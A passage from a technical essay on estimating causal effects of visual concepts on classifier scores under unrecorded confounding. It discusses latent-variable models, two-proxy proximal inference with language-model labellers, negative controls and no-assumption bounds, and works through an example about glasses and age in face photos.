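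score = 0.18 + 0.25 × glasses + 0.40 × pseudo-concept

For an older face with glasses, the equation gives 0.18 + 0.25 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.55, which is correct, as are its scores for the other three kinds of face. But its coefficient for glasses is 0.25, five times the true effect. Replacing the pseudo-concept with age in the regression gives 0.10 + 0.05 × glasses + 0.40 × age, which predicts the same scores with the correct coefficient for glasses. The projection assigns to glasses everything that age and glasses share, which is the confounding.

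Pseudo-concepts can still improve a method's score on CEBaB, the restaurant reviews in which Gao and Chen hid some of the labelled concepts, because of the way the benchmark scores an individual effect. Both the actual change and the estimated change subtract the audited model's output for the original review, so that output cancels in the difference between the two:

error = predicted output for the edited review − actual output for the edited review

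A method therefore scores well if it accurately predicts the output for edited reviews, and text features help with that even when the coefficients are biased. In the glasses example, the S-learner uses only the recorded concepts, and its predictions for edited photos are off by 0.25 on average. Adding the pseudo-concept, fixed at each photo's original value, reduces this error to 0.20, but the coefficient for glasses stays at 0.25.

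If the auditor recalculated the pseudo-concept after changing the glasses, the predictions in this example would be perfect, because the procedure would amount to a regression on age. It is unclear from Gao and Chen's formula whether they intend this recalculation. It works here only because H contains only age. Features computed from a real review also carry the concept under study, and they would keep its old value after the swap. A penalty on large coefficients would also break the exact equality, but it gives no reason to expect β to move to the right value.

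### CEVAE and the training runs that gave wrong effects

A more ambitious approach models the confounder as a hidden cause. *Causal Effect Inference with Deep Latent-Variable Models* (2017) introduced CEVAE, the causal effect variational autoencoder. Like the VAEs described earlier, it compresses data into a code and rebuilds the data from it. The code Z stands for the confounder. It generates the proxies (an image, say) and the concept, and together with the concept it generates the outcome. After training, the auditor averages over the code:

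P(Y | do(C = c)) = Σ over z of P(Y | C = c, Z = z) × P(Z = z)

The 2017 paper found CEVAE competitive with the best methods on benchmarks and more robust to hidden confounding. It also proved that the estimated effect is correct if the model recovers the joint distribution of the confounder and the data.

Rissanen and Marttinen (2021), in *A Critical Look at the Consistency of Causal Estimation*, point out that a VAE cannot, strictly speaking, recover the true confounder. They asked instead whether the estimated effect still approaches the correct value as the data grow. In the simplest case, with linear relationships, normal distributions and two separate proxies, they proved that a linear CEVAE with a one-dimensional code gives the correct effect if it has unlimited data and the best possible fit. Larger networks also came close in practice.

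Rissanen and Marttinen then gave the linear version's code one more number than it needed. From some starting values, training ended with a wrong effect but a training score indistinguishable from that of a run with the right one. This rarely happened from random starting values, because VAEs tend to leave spare numbers unused. When they prevented a linear model with a ten-number code from leaving numbers unused, the estimates became systematically wrong.

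They also tried a yes-or-no confounder, such as the older-or-younger split in the face photos. The standard CEVAE, whose code follows a bell curve, gave reasonable estimates but never reached the correct effect, however much data they added. A formula designed for binary proxies kept improving with more data. (Methods of this kind need two proxies of the confounder, which the next section discusses.) CEVAE with a binary code could find the correct effect, but on some datasets it tended to get stuck in poor solutions.

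A different failure occurred when the data contained a copy of each proxy, because rebuilding the proxies then counted double in training. The code became a record of the proxies, and the estimate matched the one obtained by adjusting for them directly, as if they were the confounder. Halving the weight on rebuilding the proxies fixed the problem. Lowering it further made the estimates wrong again, and near zero they matched the raw comparison with no adjustment. Photos contain a lot of this repetition because neighbouring pixels are nearly alike.

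A test with images confirmed that the estimated effect depends on the weight given to the image. Rissanen and Marttinen generated handwritten digits from three hidden numbers and made one of those numbers the confounder. At full weight on the image, the estimates had not settled after 500 passes through the data. At weights of 0.1 and 0.01 they settled on slightly wrong values, and at 0.05 they were almost exact. An auditor could not choose the best weight this way, because doing so requires already knowing the true effect. On records from a study of premature infants, no weight consistently gave the right effect.

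Audits of visual concepts are harder still. CEVAE's causal graph has no arrow from the concept to the proxies, which suits a medical treatment that doctors record separately from the patient's measurements. It does not suit a concept such as glasses, which are part of the photo. The latent code Z must contain enough information to rebuild the photo, so it must also encode the glasses. In the digit experiment, the concept left no trace in the image, so CEVAE did not face this difficulty.

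### What extra information adds

The theory behind these failures concerns what a dataset can reveal about its hidden causes. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, explain it with a rotation. Suppose two independent, bell-shaped numbers generate the photos, one for age and one for how prominent the glasses are. Replace them with

(age + glasses)/√2 and (age − glasses)/√2

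The new numbers are also independent and normally distributed, and a network that first undoes the replacement will generate exactly the same photos from them. The original pair therefore can't be identified from the photos. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that such a replacement exists for any fixed distribution the model assumes for its code. *Identifiable Steering via Sparse Autoencoding of Multi-Concept Shifts* (2025) makes the same point about autoencoders used to study language models, infinitely many of which fit the observations equally well.

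Rotation is a problem here because each rotated number above mixes age with glasses, so the auditor cannot adjust for age alone. If the code held only confounders, such as age and lighting, adjusting for both rotated numbers would be as good as adjusting for the originals.

Khemakhem and colleagues avoid this problem by using an additional observed variable, such as a class label or the time of a measurement. Their model, the identifiable VAE, assumes that the hidden numbers are independent of one another at each value of this variable but that their distributions differ between values. Suppose age varies a lot and the prominence of glasses varies little in one group of photos, and the reverse is true in another. Within either group, the sum and difference of age and prominence would be correlated. This violates the independence assumption, so the rotated numbers can be distinguished from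 the originals.

The theorem also requires that different codes give different images, apart from added noise. If there are n hidden numbers and k quantities describe the distribution of each, the extra variable must take at least n × k + 1 values, and the distributions must differ in enough ways across those values. The hidden numbers are then determined up to a linear mixture. Further conditions reduce this to a change of order and a separate recoding of each number. These conditions exclude the case where the hidden numbers are normally distributed and only their means change with the extra variable.

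A binary concept and a binary outcome have four combinations, so n × k can be at most 3. That is enough for three factors that differ only in spread, or for one factor that differs in both average and spread. Khemakhem and colleagues used many more groups in their experiments, 40 of 1,000 examples each, to recover five hidden numbers. The recovered numbers had a correlation above 0.95 with the true ones, while an ordinary VAE and two variants failed. Ten binary concepts would give 1,024 combinations, but many would contain few photos or none.

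Some of the assumptions fit audit data badly. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) criticises the independence assumption as restrictive because the model cannot represent hidden factors that depend on each other. Age and grey hair, for example, depend on each other in face photos. Text poses a further problem because words are discrete. The published version of the identifiable VAE paper extended the theorem to discrete data, but Khemakhem and colleagues later found an error in the proof and withdrew that claim.

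A method can also do without the extra variable by assuming more about the data. *Controlling for discrete unmeasured confounding in nonlinear causal models* (2024) corrects for a hidden confounder that takes a limited number of values. It assumes that each example is drawn from one of several bell curves, with the confounder determining which one, and then transformed by a function made of linear pieces. An auditor would find it hard to defend that assumption for a collection of face photos.

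### UnCoVAEr

*Identifiable Estimation of Causal Concept Effects under Visual Latent Confounding* applies this line of work to concept audits. Its model, UnCoVAEr (unobserved confounding variational autoencoder), uses the recorded concepts and the outcomes as the additional variables. The paper proves that, under standard assumptions, the representation the model learns is sufficient for adjustment.

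The general theory suggests why concepts and outcomes are a sensible choice. Older faces are more common among photos with glasses and among photos with high scores, so the mix of ages differs between combinations of glasses and score. A factor unrelated to both, such as background colour, has the same mix in every combination. Differences between the combinations therefore carry information about the confounders.

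Each of these variables carries a risk, though. In the identifiable VAE, the photo depends on the additional variable only through the code. If that variable is the glasses label, the code has to contain the glasses, because they are visible in the photo. Giving the label separately to the part of the network that builds the image would avoid this but change the model, so the original theorem would no longer apply as it stands.

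Computing a code from the outcome, here each photo's score, creates another problem, because adjusting for that code holds part of the score fixed. In the extreme case, the code stores the score itself and the estimated effect is zero. CEVAE's formula avoids this by averaging over the overall distribution of the code. Any proof that a representation is sufficient for adjustment has to rule out both problems, and an auditor should find the assumptions that do so before relying on the proof.

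On MorphoMNIST, a set of handwritten digits with measured properties such as stroke thickness, and on the CelebA photos, UnCoVAEr had less bias than methods that adjust for image features, methods that generate counterfactual images and other latent-variable models. This makes it a good candidate for an audit's shortlist, but it doesn't establish that the remaining bias is small enough. For a finding about glasses, that bias would have to be small compared with 0.05. The "standard assumptions" matter just as much. In this family of models, they typically restrict how the hidden factors vary and how they produce the image, and an auditor cannot check them from the photos alone.

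### Good predictions from the wrong factor

Developers often justify a learned representation by showing that it reconstructs the images accurately or predicts the outcome well. Accurate reconstruction is a poor sign here, because if Z holds enough information to reconstruct the photo, that includes the glasses. An auditor who adjusts for Z is then adjusting for the whole image again.

Predicting the outcome is no better as a test, because the strongest predictor need not be a confounder. Suppose bright lighting adds 0.45 to the face classifier's score and occurs in a random half of the photos, regardless of whether the person wears glasses. A representation that captures only lighting explains 53% of the variation in scores, while one that captures only age explains 47%. An auditor who chose the better predictor would adjust for lighting, which leaves the estimated effect of glasses at 0.25,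 whereas adjusting for age gives the correct 0.05.

Training runs that share a design can share an error, so agreement between them is not conclusive either. The experiments in *A Causal Bootstrap for Diverse Image Generation under Unobserved Confounding* instead vary a model setting to look for different predicted effects, and check whether these are compatible with the observed data.

The direct way to test whether a representation has recovered a confounder is to compare the two, which is possible only if someone can name the confounder. An auditor who suspects age can label it on a random sample and correct the estimate with those labels, which requires far weaker assumptions than recovering age from pixels. Recovery would be most valuable for a confounder nobody has thought of, but this test can't be run in that case.

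An auditor can at least test the method on another confounder that the collection has labels for, such as the sex of the person. She hides those labels, runs the method, and checks whether the estimate matches the one that uses them. If it doesn't, she has a strong reason to drop the method. A match shows that the method can recover a factor as easy to see as sex, but a confounder that everyone overlooked may well be harder to see.

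## When are imperfect proxies good enough?

An imperfect proxy for a confounder is good enough when the auditor knows how often it is wrong, or when she has a second proxy whose mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If she adjusts for one proxy as though it were the confounder, most of the bias can remain.

### Adjusting for a noisy guess

In the earlier example of 10,000 photos, glasses add 0.05 to the score and the raw difference is 0.25. Nobody has recorded age, but the auditor has a guess of "older" or "younger" for each person. The guess is right for 80% of older people (its sensitivity) and 80% of younger people (its specificity), and the mistakes are random.

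| Glasses | Guess | Photos | Share really older | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Older | 3,100 | 90% | 0.511 |
| No | Older | 1,600 | 50% | 0.300 |
| Yes | Younger | 1,900 | 37% | 0.297 |
| No | Younger | 3,400 | 6% | 0.124 |

People with the same age guess still differ in actual age. Glasses appear to add 0.211 among the faces guessed older and 0.174 among those guessed younger. Weighting these figures by each group's share of the photos (47% and 53%) gives 0.19, so the adjustment removes less than a third of the bias. The bias shrinks slowly as the guesses become more accurate. At 95% accuracy the estimate is 0.10, still double the true effect, and at 99% it is 0.06.

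Adjusting for a proxy with random errors generally reduces the bias from a yes-or-no confounder. Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2016) point out in *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder* that when the confounder has more than two categories, even reducing the bias seems to need extra assumptions.

### Correcting with known error rates

If the auditor knows the sensitivity and specificity, she can undo the mixing with the rescaling that Egami and Shin apply to imperfect labels. She takes the share of photos guessed "older", subtracts the rate of "older" guesses among younger people, 0.20, and divides by 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. Among photos with glasses, 62% are guessed "older", so the true share of older faces is (0.62 − 0.20)/0.60 = 0.70. She can separate the scores in the same way. Photos with glasses have an average score of 0.43, and those guessed "older"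 contribute 0.62 × 0.511 = 0.317 to that average. The faces that really are older contribute (0.317 − 0.20 × 0.43)/0.60 = 0.385, and dividing this by their share, 0.70, gives their average score, 0.55. Repeating this for the other groups recovers all four original scores and the true effect of 0.05.

Now suppose she believes the sensitivity is 0.9 when it is 0.8. The rescaling then puts the share of older faces with glasses at 0.60 instead of 0.70, and some older faces are counted in the "younger" average, which rises from 0.15 to 0.25. Her estimate is 0.10, double the true effect, and nothing in the results reveals the mistake. If she had assumed 0.7 instead, the estimate would have been −0.10, but the average score for younger faces with glasses would have been −0.20. A score cannot be negative, so she would have known that something was wrong.

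A random hand-labelled sample would supply the proxy's error rates, though an auditor who has one can use it to correct the estimate directly. Rates taken from a published test on other photos could easily differ by ten points. The rates must also be the same for photos with and without glasses.

When a confounder has more than two categories, the proxy's error rates form a table with one column for each true category. According to *Identifying Causal Effects Using a Single Proxy Variable* (2026), the proxy is good enough if it has at least as many values as the confounder and no column is a weighted sum of the others. A proxy with only two values, older and younger, therefore can't correct for three age groups that matter separately.

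### A second proxy in place of the error rates

Suppose the auditor does not know the error rates but has two guesses, Z and W, each right 80% of the time, with unrelated mistakes. Among photos with glasses, W is "older" for 62%, against 47% in the whole collection. She can sort these photos by Z and reweight the two groups until W is "older" for 47% of them as well. Since W depends on nothing but age, matching the rate of W also matches the share of older faces. The weight on the group with Z = older is

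q = [P(W = older) − P(W = older | Z = younger, C)] / [P(W = older | Z = older, C) − P(W = older | Z = younger, C)]

where C is the concept, here glasses or no glasses. With glasses, q is 0.15 and the reweighted average score is 0.15 × 0.511 + 0.85 × 0.297 = 0.33. Without glasses, q is 0.89 and the average is 0.28. The difference is 0.05, the true effect, and the auditor never had to learn how accurate either guess was.

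This is the binary case of a formula that Miao and colleagues proved. It founded what statisticians now call proximal causal inference. It rests on four conditions, in which U is the unrecorded confounder, Y the outcome, and ⊥ means "is independent of":

- W ⊥ C | U. Given the confounder, the concept has no connection with W.
- Z ⊥ Y | C, U. Given the concept and the confounder, Z has no connection with the outcome.
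- W ⊥ Z | U. The two proxies go together only because of the confounder.
- Completeness. Both proxies vary enough with U. In symbols, if E[g(U) | Z, C = c] = 0 at every value of Z, then g(U) must be zero, so no pattern in the confounder leaves Z unmoved. (A similar condition involves W.)

These conditions can be conditional on recorded confounders. U and the recorded confounders must also account for all the confounding, and overlap must hold given both. For example, if U is age, two guesses of a person's age don't correct for confounding by unrecorded lighting.

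The proxy Z may be connected with the concept, and the proxy W with the outcome. *Automating the Selection of Proxy Variables of Unmeasured Confounders* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of whether flu shots prevent hospital stays for flu. People who look after their health are more likely to get the shot. A history of annual check-ups can serve as Z, since check-ups do not prevent flu, and hospital stays for injuries can serve as W, since the shot does not prevent injuries.

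An older method, from Kuroki and Pearl (2014), recovers the error rates themselves. *Comparing Two Proxy Methods for Causal Identification* (Guo, Ogburn and Shpitser, 2025) compares it with the formula from Miao and colleagues. Kuroki and Pearl's method treats the outcome as a third measurement of the confounder, much as Egami and Shin use a third labeller, so W, Z and Y must all be independent given the confounder and the concept. The formula from Miao and colleagues allows W to affect the outcome directly, but it recovers only the effect, not the error rates.

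### What the auditor can check

None of the three independence conditions can be tested in general, because each concerns examples that share the same value of an unrecorded variable. Ai and Shan (2025), in *Efficient Estimation of Average Treatment Effects with Unmeasured Confounding and Proxies*, suggest using the timing of measurements to satisfy the conditions. In a study of air pollution and hospital admissions, pollution measured after the admissions can serve as Z and admissions from before the pollution as W, because the future does not affect the past. An audit of hiring decisions might find proxies this way, but a classifier's score on a photo involves no such sequence of measurements over time.

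The auditor can partly check completeness. If the confounder has two values, completeness holds as long as W and Z are correlated both among photos with glasses and among photos without, which she can see in the data. But she has to know how many values the confounder has, and Guo and colleagues note that completeness cannot in general be verified for continuous confounders.

Even when the condition holds, it can hold too weakly to be useful. With 10,000 photos and two guesses that are each 80% accurate, the 95% margin of error is about ±0.015. With two 60% guesses it is about ±0.13, so a true effect of 0.05 could not be distinguished from zero or from 0.15. The margin grows because q divides by the difference that Z makes to W, which is small when both proxies are poor. For continuous proxies, the division becomes an integral equation in which small errors in the data can turn into large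 errors in the estimate. Ai and Shan's method estimates the effect more precisely from the same data, but it needs the same assumptions.

When the proxies have too few categories to estimate an effect, it may still be possible to test whether there is one. Suppose the confounder has three levels, W has three values and Z has only two. If glasses have no effect, differences in W must account for any differences in average score between the four combinations of glasses and Z. Miao and colleagues test for an effect by checking for score differences that W does not account for. If the independence conditions hold, this test could support a finding that a tool reacts to a concept, but it can't show how strongly.

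### Proxies read from text by two models

Where would two such proxies come from? Chen, Bhattacharya and Keith (2024), in *Proximal Causal Inference with Text Data*, get them from written records. Their method suits a confounder that someone can name but nobody has labelled:

1. Keep only text written before the treatment (the counterpart of the concept here).
2. Pick two separate pieces of text about each person, such as a nurse's notes and a heart scan report.
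3. Have one language model guess the confounder from the first piece and a different model guess it from the second, without training examples.
4. Compute the odds ratio between the two guesses, given the recorded confounders. Stop unless its whole 95% interval lies between 1 and a chosen limit.
5. Regress W on the treatment, Z and the recorded confounders, then regress the outcome on the treatment, the predicted W and the recorded confounders. The treatment's coefficient in the second regression is the estimate.

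The odds ratio is the number of cases where both guesses are yes times the number where both are no, divided by the product of the counts for the two kinds of disagreement. It is 1 when the guesses are unrelated, which suggests that at least one of them carries no information about the confounder. It is infinite when the guesses are identical. Chen and colleagues set the limit at 2 in their experiments and leave the choice to the analyst elsewhere.

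In a simulation with a true effect of 1.3, they varied the number of texts and models. (One of the "models" had been trained on the true confounder, so this was an easy case.)

| Source of the two proxies | 95% interval for the odds ratio | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Two texts, one model | 1.35 to 1.42 | 1.304 |
| Two texts, two models | 1.82 to 1.94 | 1.343 |
| One text, two models | 7.9 to 8.4 | 1.407 |
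| One text, one model | about 10¹⁶ | 1.430 |

The separate texts did most of the work. Giving the same text to a second model only reduced the bias from 0.130 to 0.107.

A harder test used real notes and diagnoses from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care patients, with invented treatments and outcomes. The models were Flan-T5 XXL and OLMo-7B. Using only one model was not enough, even with two texts, possibly because Flan tended to give similar answers whatever the note contained. Two combinations passed the check, one for clogged coronary arteries and one for heart failure, and both gave estimates with low bias and intervals that included the true value. The combinations that failed were mostly biased. In one, some patients had lung cancer, which was not recorded as a confounder but affected both sets of notes. In another, the two sets of guesses about high blood pressure were right only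 49% and 52% of the time.

Two passes are weak evidence for a rule, and the glasses example shows that the odds-ratio limit of 2 can fail in both directions. In the valid pair, where each guess is 80% accurate, the guesses agree on "older" for 3,100 photos and on "younger" for 3,700, and disagree in each direction for 1,600. The odds ratio is 4.5, so the check rejects a pair that gives exactly the right answer. If the guesses are instead 60% accurate and W copies Z in a tenth of the photos, the odds ratio is 1.7, with an interval of about 1.6 to 1.9, so the check accepts the pair even though its estimate of 0.20 is wrong.

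The check can catch useless proxies and near-duplicates, but passing it doesn't show that a pair is good enough. A sensible limit depends on how accurate the guesses are, which the auditor doesn't know. The check also measures only how the proxies relate to each other, so it can miss a proxy that the concept affects.

### Two models looking at the same photo

That last gap matters a lot for concept audits because the photo shows the glasses. Suppose Z is valid but the model behind W treats glasses as a sign of age, so it guesses "older" ten percentage points more often when a face has them, in both age groups. The two-proxy formula then gives −0.02, and the auditor reports that glasses slightly lower the score. The odds ratio is 5.2 instead of 4.5, a difference too small to alert the auditor. A photo that contains the concept is like text written after the treatment, which Chen and colleagues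 exclude from the start.

The other problem is that proxies can share mistakes, because soft lighting or heavy makeup can mislead any model that looks at the face. If W copies Z in half of the photos and is otherwise an independent guess that is right 80% of the time, the estimate is 0.16. If W always copies Z, q becomes 0.47 both with and without glasses, and the formula gives 0.19, the same as ordinary adjustment.

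Language models from different companies share mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, when chance would give 33%. Pairs of more accurate models agreed more often. When 20 models rated how well CVs fitted job descriptions, the errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. Some of this correlation may come from errors in the human ratings, which would affect both models' measured errors in the same way. By comparison, the correlation is 0.5 in the example where W copies Z half of the time.

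Later tests on other tasks also found that models make correlated errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time, and a majority vote of 15 models was less accurate than the best single model.

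For multiple labellers, Egami and Shin recommend using models from different families, varying the prompts randomly, and conditioning on text features that make labelling hard. The first two take little effort and are worth doing. The third is hard to apply to a confounder, because conditioning on a rich summary of the photo, which would include the glasses, would destroy overlap.

I think an auditor should look for at least one proxy outside the photo. A first name could serve as Z, because names go in and out of fashion and the classifier never sees them. W could be an age guess from another photo of the same person without glasses. But names also carry information about ethnicity, so if the classifier responds to ethnicity, the name isn't a valid Z unless the auditor adjusts for ethnicity.

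### When some proxies are invalid

Much recent work assumes that analysts will choose some invalid proxies. *Adaptive Proximal Causal Inference with Some Invalid Proxies* (Rakshit, Shi and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2025) uses a linear model with one valid W and many candidates for Z. For each candidate, it compares how strongly the candidate predicts the outcome with how strongly it predicts W. A valid candidate predicts both only through the confounder, so the ratio of the two strengths is the same for all valid candidates. If four candidates have ratios of 1, 1, 1 and 2, the last looks invalid. If the ratios are 1, 1, 2 and 2, analysts cannot tell from the data which pair is valid. The method therefore requires a limit on the number of invalid candidates, and its median estimator requires more than half to be valid. An extension also allows some invalid choices of W, still within a linear model.

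*Fortified Proximal Causal Inference with Many Invalid Proxies* (Yu, Shi and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2025) requires neither a linear model nor a majority of valid candidates for Z. The analyst only has to state a minimum number of valid candidates, without knowing which ones are valid. If she is unsure of the number, she can lower it step by step, since the answer should stop changing once the stated minimum is correct. But W must be valid, and in a photo audit W is often the proxy in doubt.

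Xie and colleagues go further by having an algorithm pick both proxies from patterns in the covariances. They assume that relationships are linear, that the number of confounders is known, and that no covariance pattern arises by coincidence. Yes-or-no concepts and classifier scores fit these assumptions poorly. Tang and Wang (2026), in *Proximal Causal Learning under Unmeasured Confounding*, train neural networks to sort recorded variables into proxies for the treatment, proxies for the outcome, and shared proxies. Their method matched or beat existing ones on benchmarks, but a training objective computed from recorded variables cannot confirm that variables are independent given an unrecorded one.

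Other methods relax the requirement to know each proxy's role. *Causal Inference with Categorical Unobserved Confounder via Mixture Learning* (2026) does not require the analyst to specify which proxy is Z and which is W, but it needs three proxies that are independent given the confounder. That condition is hard to satisfy when the proxies come from three models applied to the same image. *A proxy-based approach for unmeasured confounding in electronic health records research* (2025) also allows uncertainty about whether a variable is a cause or a consequence of the confounder, but the analyst must be able to infer from the data how the proxies relate to the confounder.

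*Identification multiplicity across study designs* (2026) explains why agreement among most pairs of proxies is weak evidence for the answer they give. Every pair that includes the same bad proxy can share its error, so the pairs are not independent checks.

*Proximal Balancing for Causal Effect Estimation under Unmeasured Confounding* (Jung, 2026) presents the approach that fits images best. It divides the proxy, such as a photo, into blocks and sets one aside. A network then summarises the other blocks so that, among examples with the same summary, the held-out block looks the same with and without the treatment. If this works, the analyst adjusts for the summary in the ordinary way, without having to assign roles or invert an equation. The held-out block must have no link with the treatment beyond the confounder and the other blocks, and it must reflect every part of the confounder that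 matters for the outcome. When nobody knows which block qualifies, the algorithm tries many splits, keeps those that balance, and uses the estimate shared by the largest group of them. This fails if the bad splits give matching estimates and outnumber the good ones.

Jung tested the algorithm on 5,856 chest X-rays of children, with a simulated treatment, a simulated outcome and a true effect of 1. The hidden confounder was a pneumonia classifier's score for each X-ray, so the image fully determined it. The treatment left a mark in the central strip of each image. The algorithm excluded that strip in all 50 datasets. Its average error was 0.14, compared with 0.27 for a network that adjusted for the whole image. When Jung made the mark stronger, the network's error grew to 0.57, while the algorithm's stayed at or below 0.14.

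This method might work for glasses, since age also shows in the hair, forehead and neck. It would not work for skin tone, because it cannot help when every block contains traces of the concept.

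## Which assumptions can the data test, and how far could the answer move?

An auditor can use her data to test overlap and label accuracy. She can sometimes show that a proxy is bad or that a confounder is missing, but she can never show that no confounder is missing. If she assumes nothing about missing confounders, the possible effects of a yes-or-no concept on a score between 0 and 1 always span a range of width 1 that includes zero. Sensitivity analysis narrows this range by assuming a stated limit on how strong a missing confounder could be.

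### Sorting the assumptions

| Assumption | What the auditor can do with data |
|---|---|
| Overlap on the recorded variables | Check it |
| Accurate labels | Check it on a random hand-labelled sample |
| Valid proxies | Sometimes refute it, never confirm it |
| No leftover confounder that also affects a negative control | Sometimes refute it, never confirm it |
| No other unrecorded confounder | Neither |
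| Correct recovery of a confounder from the image or text | Neither |
| Overlap on the unrecorded confounders | Neither |

To check overlap, the auditor fits a model that predicts the concept from the variables she adjusts for, then counts the examples with predicted probabilities close to 0 or 1. In the collection of 10,000 face photos, 78% of older people and 27% of younger people wear glasses, so if she had age labels, she would find plenty of photos with and without glasses in both age groups.

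This check covers only recorded variables, but the theory of Chernozhukov and colleagues requires overlap for recorded and unrecorded confounders together. Suppose nobody had labelled age and every older person wore glasses. The auditor would see thousands of photos with glasses and thousands without, and not notice that overlap failed for older faces.

The data can sometimes refute a proxy condition, because a false one can produce an impossible result, such as the negative average score in the earlier example of a noisy age guess. But other false conditions give results that look normal, and a bad pair of proxies can pass the odds-ratio check.

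### Negative controls and placebo concepts

A negative control is an outcome that the concept cannot affect but that the suspected confounders can. Suppose the auditor crops every photo to the part of the face below the eyes, which removes the glasses, and runs the classifier on the crops. If the classifier detects age as well from the mouth and chin as from the whole face, the crops from people with glasses will still score 0.40 × (0.70 − 0.20) = 0.20 higher. Glasses cannot have caused that gap, so something else must differ between the two groups.

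Subtracting the crops' gap of 0.20 from the raw difference of 0.25 gives the correct effect of 0.05, but this method works only if the confounder affects both outcomes equally. If the classifier responded half as strongly to age in the crops, their gap would be 0.10 and the subtraction would give 0.15.

A placebo concept, conversely, cannot affect the outcome but is linked to the suspected confounders. For example, among people photographed without glasses, the auditor could compare those who own reading glasses with those who don't. The reading glasses don't appear in the photos, so a gap in the classifier's scores would point to a confounder such as age. Goyal and colleagues test an image editor with a random label, which would not help here because it has no link with age.

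A gap can also mean that the control is poor. For example, glasses might cast shadows on the cheeks, which the crops would keep. The absence of a gap is only weak evidence against confounding, because a control reveals only the confounders that affect it. If the missing confounder were the lighting on the forehead, cropping would remove it along with the glasses, and the control would show no gap even though the bias remained. *Making sense of sensitivity* (Cinelli and Hazlett, 2020) makes the same point about placebo tests in general, noting that passing them is consistent with having no unobserved confounder but doesn't prove it.

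### The range that assumes nothing about confounding

An auditor can bound the error in the estimate without assuming anything about confounding. The effect of glasses is the average score if everyone wore them minus the average score if nobody did. Half the people wear glasses, and they average 0.43 with them on. The other half's average with glasses is unknown, but it must lie between 0 and 1. Similarly, the half who don't wear glasses average 0.18, and the average that wearers would score without theirs is unknown but must lie between 0 and 1.

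everyone with glasses: 0.5 × 0.43 + 0.5 × (0 to 1) = 0.215 to 0.715

everyone without glasses: 0.5 × 0.18 + 0.5 × (0 to 1) = 0.090 to 0.590

The smallest possible effect is 0.215 − 0.590 = −0.375, and the largest is 0.715 − 0.090 = 0.625. These are the no-assumption bounds, which the economist Charles Manski published in 1990.

Their width is 1 whatever the data, so more photos do not narrow them. If a share p of the photos show the concept, the first line has an unknown score for the other 1 − p, so its range has width 1 − p. The second line has an unknown score for the share p, so its range has width p. Subtracting one range from the other adds their widths, which gives (1 − p) + p = 1.

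The range also always includes zero, because the data can't rule out that each face would have scored the same with and without glasses. These bounds alone can therefore never show that a concept has an effect, but they can rule out very large effects, in this case any above 0.625.

Narrower limits on the unknown scores give a narrower range. *Simple yet Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding* (2021) replaces 0 and 1 with m and M, the lowest and highest average outcome for any group of people who share the same confounder values, with or without the concept. The width is then M − m. Scores in the photo collection run from 0.10 to 0.55, which as limits give a range from −0.10 to 0.35. Using the observed scores as limits requires overlap on the missing confounder, which the auditor can't check. *Simple yet Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Any Contrast Under Unmeasured Confounding*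 (2024) extends the method to ratios and other comparisons.

### Models with a similar fit and different effects

A model that learns a hidden confounder gives one effect from this range, and a good fit to the images does not show that this effect is correct. *A Causal Bootstrap for Diverse Image Generation under Unobserved Confounding* illustrates this with an experiment on CelebA. The researchers set the chance of the label "young" at 90% for faces labelled "attractive" and 10% for the rest, then hid the "attractive" label. For comparison, they made a reference set in which the two labels were unrelated. They trained several models on the confounded photos and used each one to estimate how common heavy makeup would be if "young" were set to absent or present.

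| | Not young | Young | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rate of heavy makeup | 0.46 | 0.31 | −0.15 |
| True rate, from the reference set | 0.33 | 0.46 | +0.13 |
| VAE | 0.46 | 0.30 | −0.16 |
| ANCM, an earlier causal model | 0.49 | 0.48 | −0.01 |
| CAUVADE, weight 0 | 0.42 | 0.44 | +0.02 |
| CAUVADE, weight 1 | 0.57 | 0.51 | −0.06 |
| CAUVADE, weight 10 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| CAUVADE, weight 100 | 0.40 | 0.39 | −0.01 |

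The observed contrast has the wrong sign. The no-assumption bounds run from −0.59 to +0.41, so they include both the observed contrast and the true one.

Random restarts did not reveal the problem. The VAE's rates varied by only 0.01 or 0.02 between training runs. For ANCM, the rate for "not young" stayed between 0.489 and 0.501, although the true rate was 0.33. An auditor who took the agreement between runs as confirmation would have trusted a wrong estimate.

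CAUVADE, the new model in the study, is designed to reveal disagreement between predictions. It assigns each photo to one of eight hidden groups that represent the confounder, and a weighted term in its training objective favors uncertain assignments. The researchers train the model at several weights and compare its predictions. They prove that, under smoothness conditions, halving a small weight halves the change in the predicted images but cuts the loss of fit to a quarter. The predicted effect can therefore change while the fit stays almost the same. On CelebA, the reconstruction error per pixel stayed between 0.0216 and 0.0237 at every weight.

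The fit to the labels varied more, with the typical error in the joint shares of "young" and "heavy makeup" ranging from 0.006 to 0.039 across the weights. An error of 0.039 in each of the four shares could move the observed contrast by about 0.15. The four CAUVADE contrasts differ by only 0.08, so some of that difference may come from the fit. The no-assumption bounds are firmer evidence that the data do not determine the effect, because they follow from arithmetic.

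None of CAUVADE's contrasts reaches the true +0.13, and all four of its rates for "not young" miss the true 0.33. The researchers state that the method is not guaranteed to cover the possible effects, so an auditor should not report the spread of its estimates as an uncertainty range. Heavy makeup is an attribute of the photo rather than a classifier's output, so an auditor could not have avoided the problem by editing photos and querying a model.

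In a second experiment, on coloured digits, the version of the model that fitted the labels best recovered the hidden confounder least accurately. The researchers knew the confounder's true distribution and measured how far the learned one was from it. At weights of 1, 10 and 100, the distances were 0.19, 0.37 and 0.57, while the errors in the label shares were 0.052, 0.041 and 0.008.

An auditor can use the bounds to discard any such model that predicts a rate outside them, because that model cannot match the observed data. Half of CAUVADE's predictions on the digits fell outside the bounds when it used two hidden groups, but none did when it used six.

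### Limiting how much a confounder could explain

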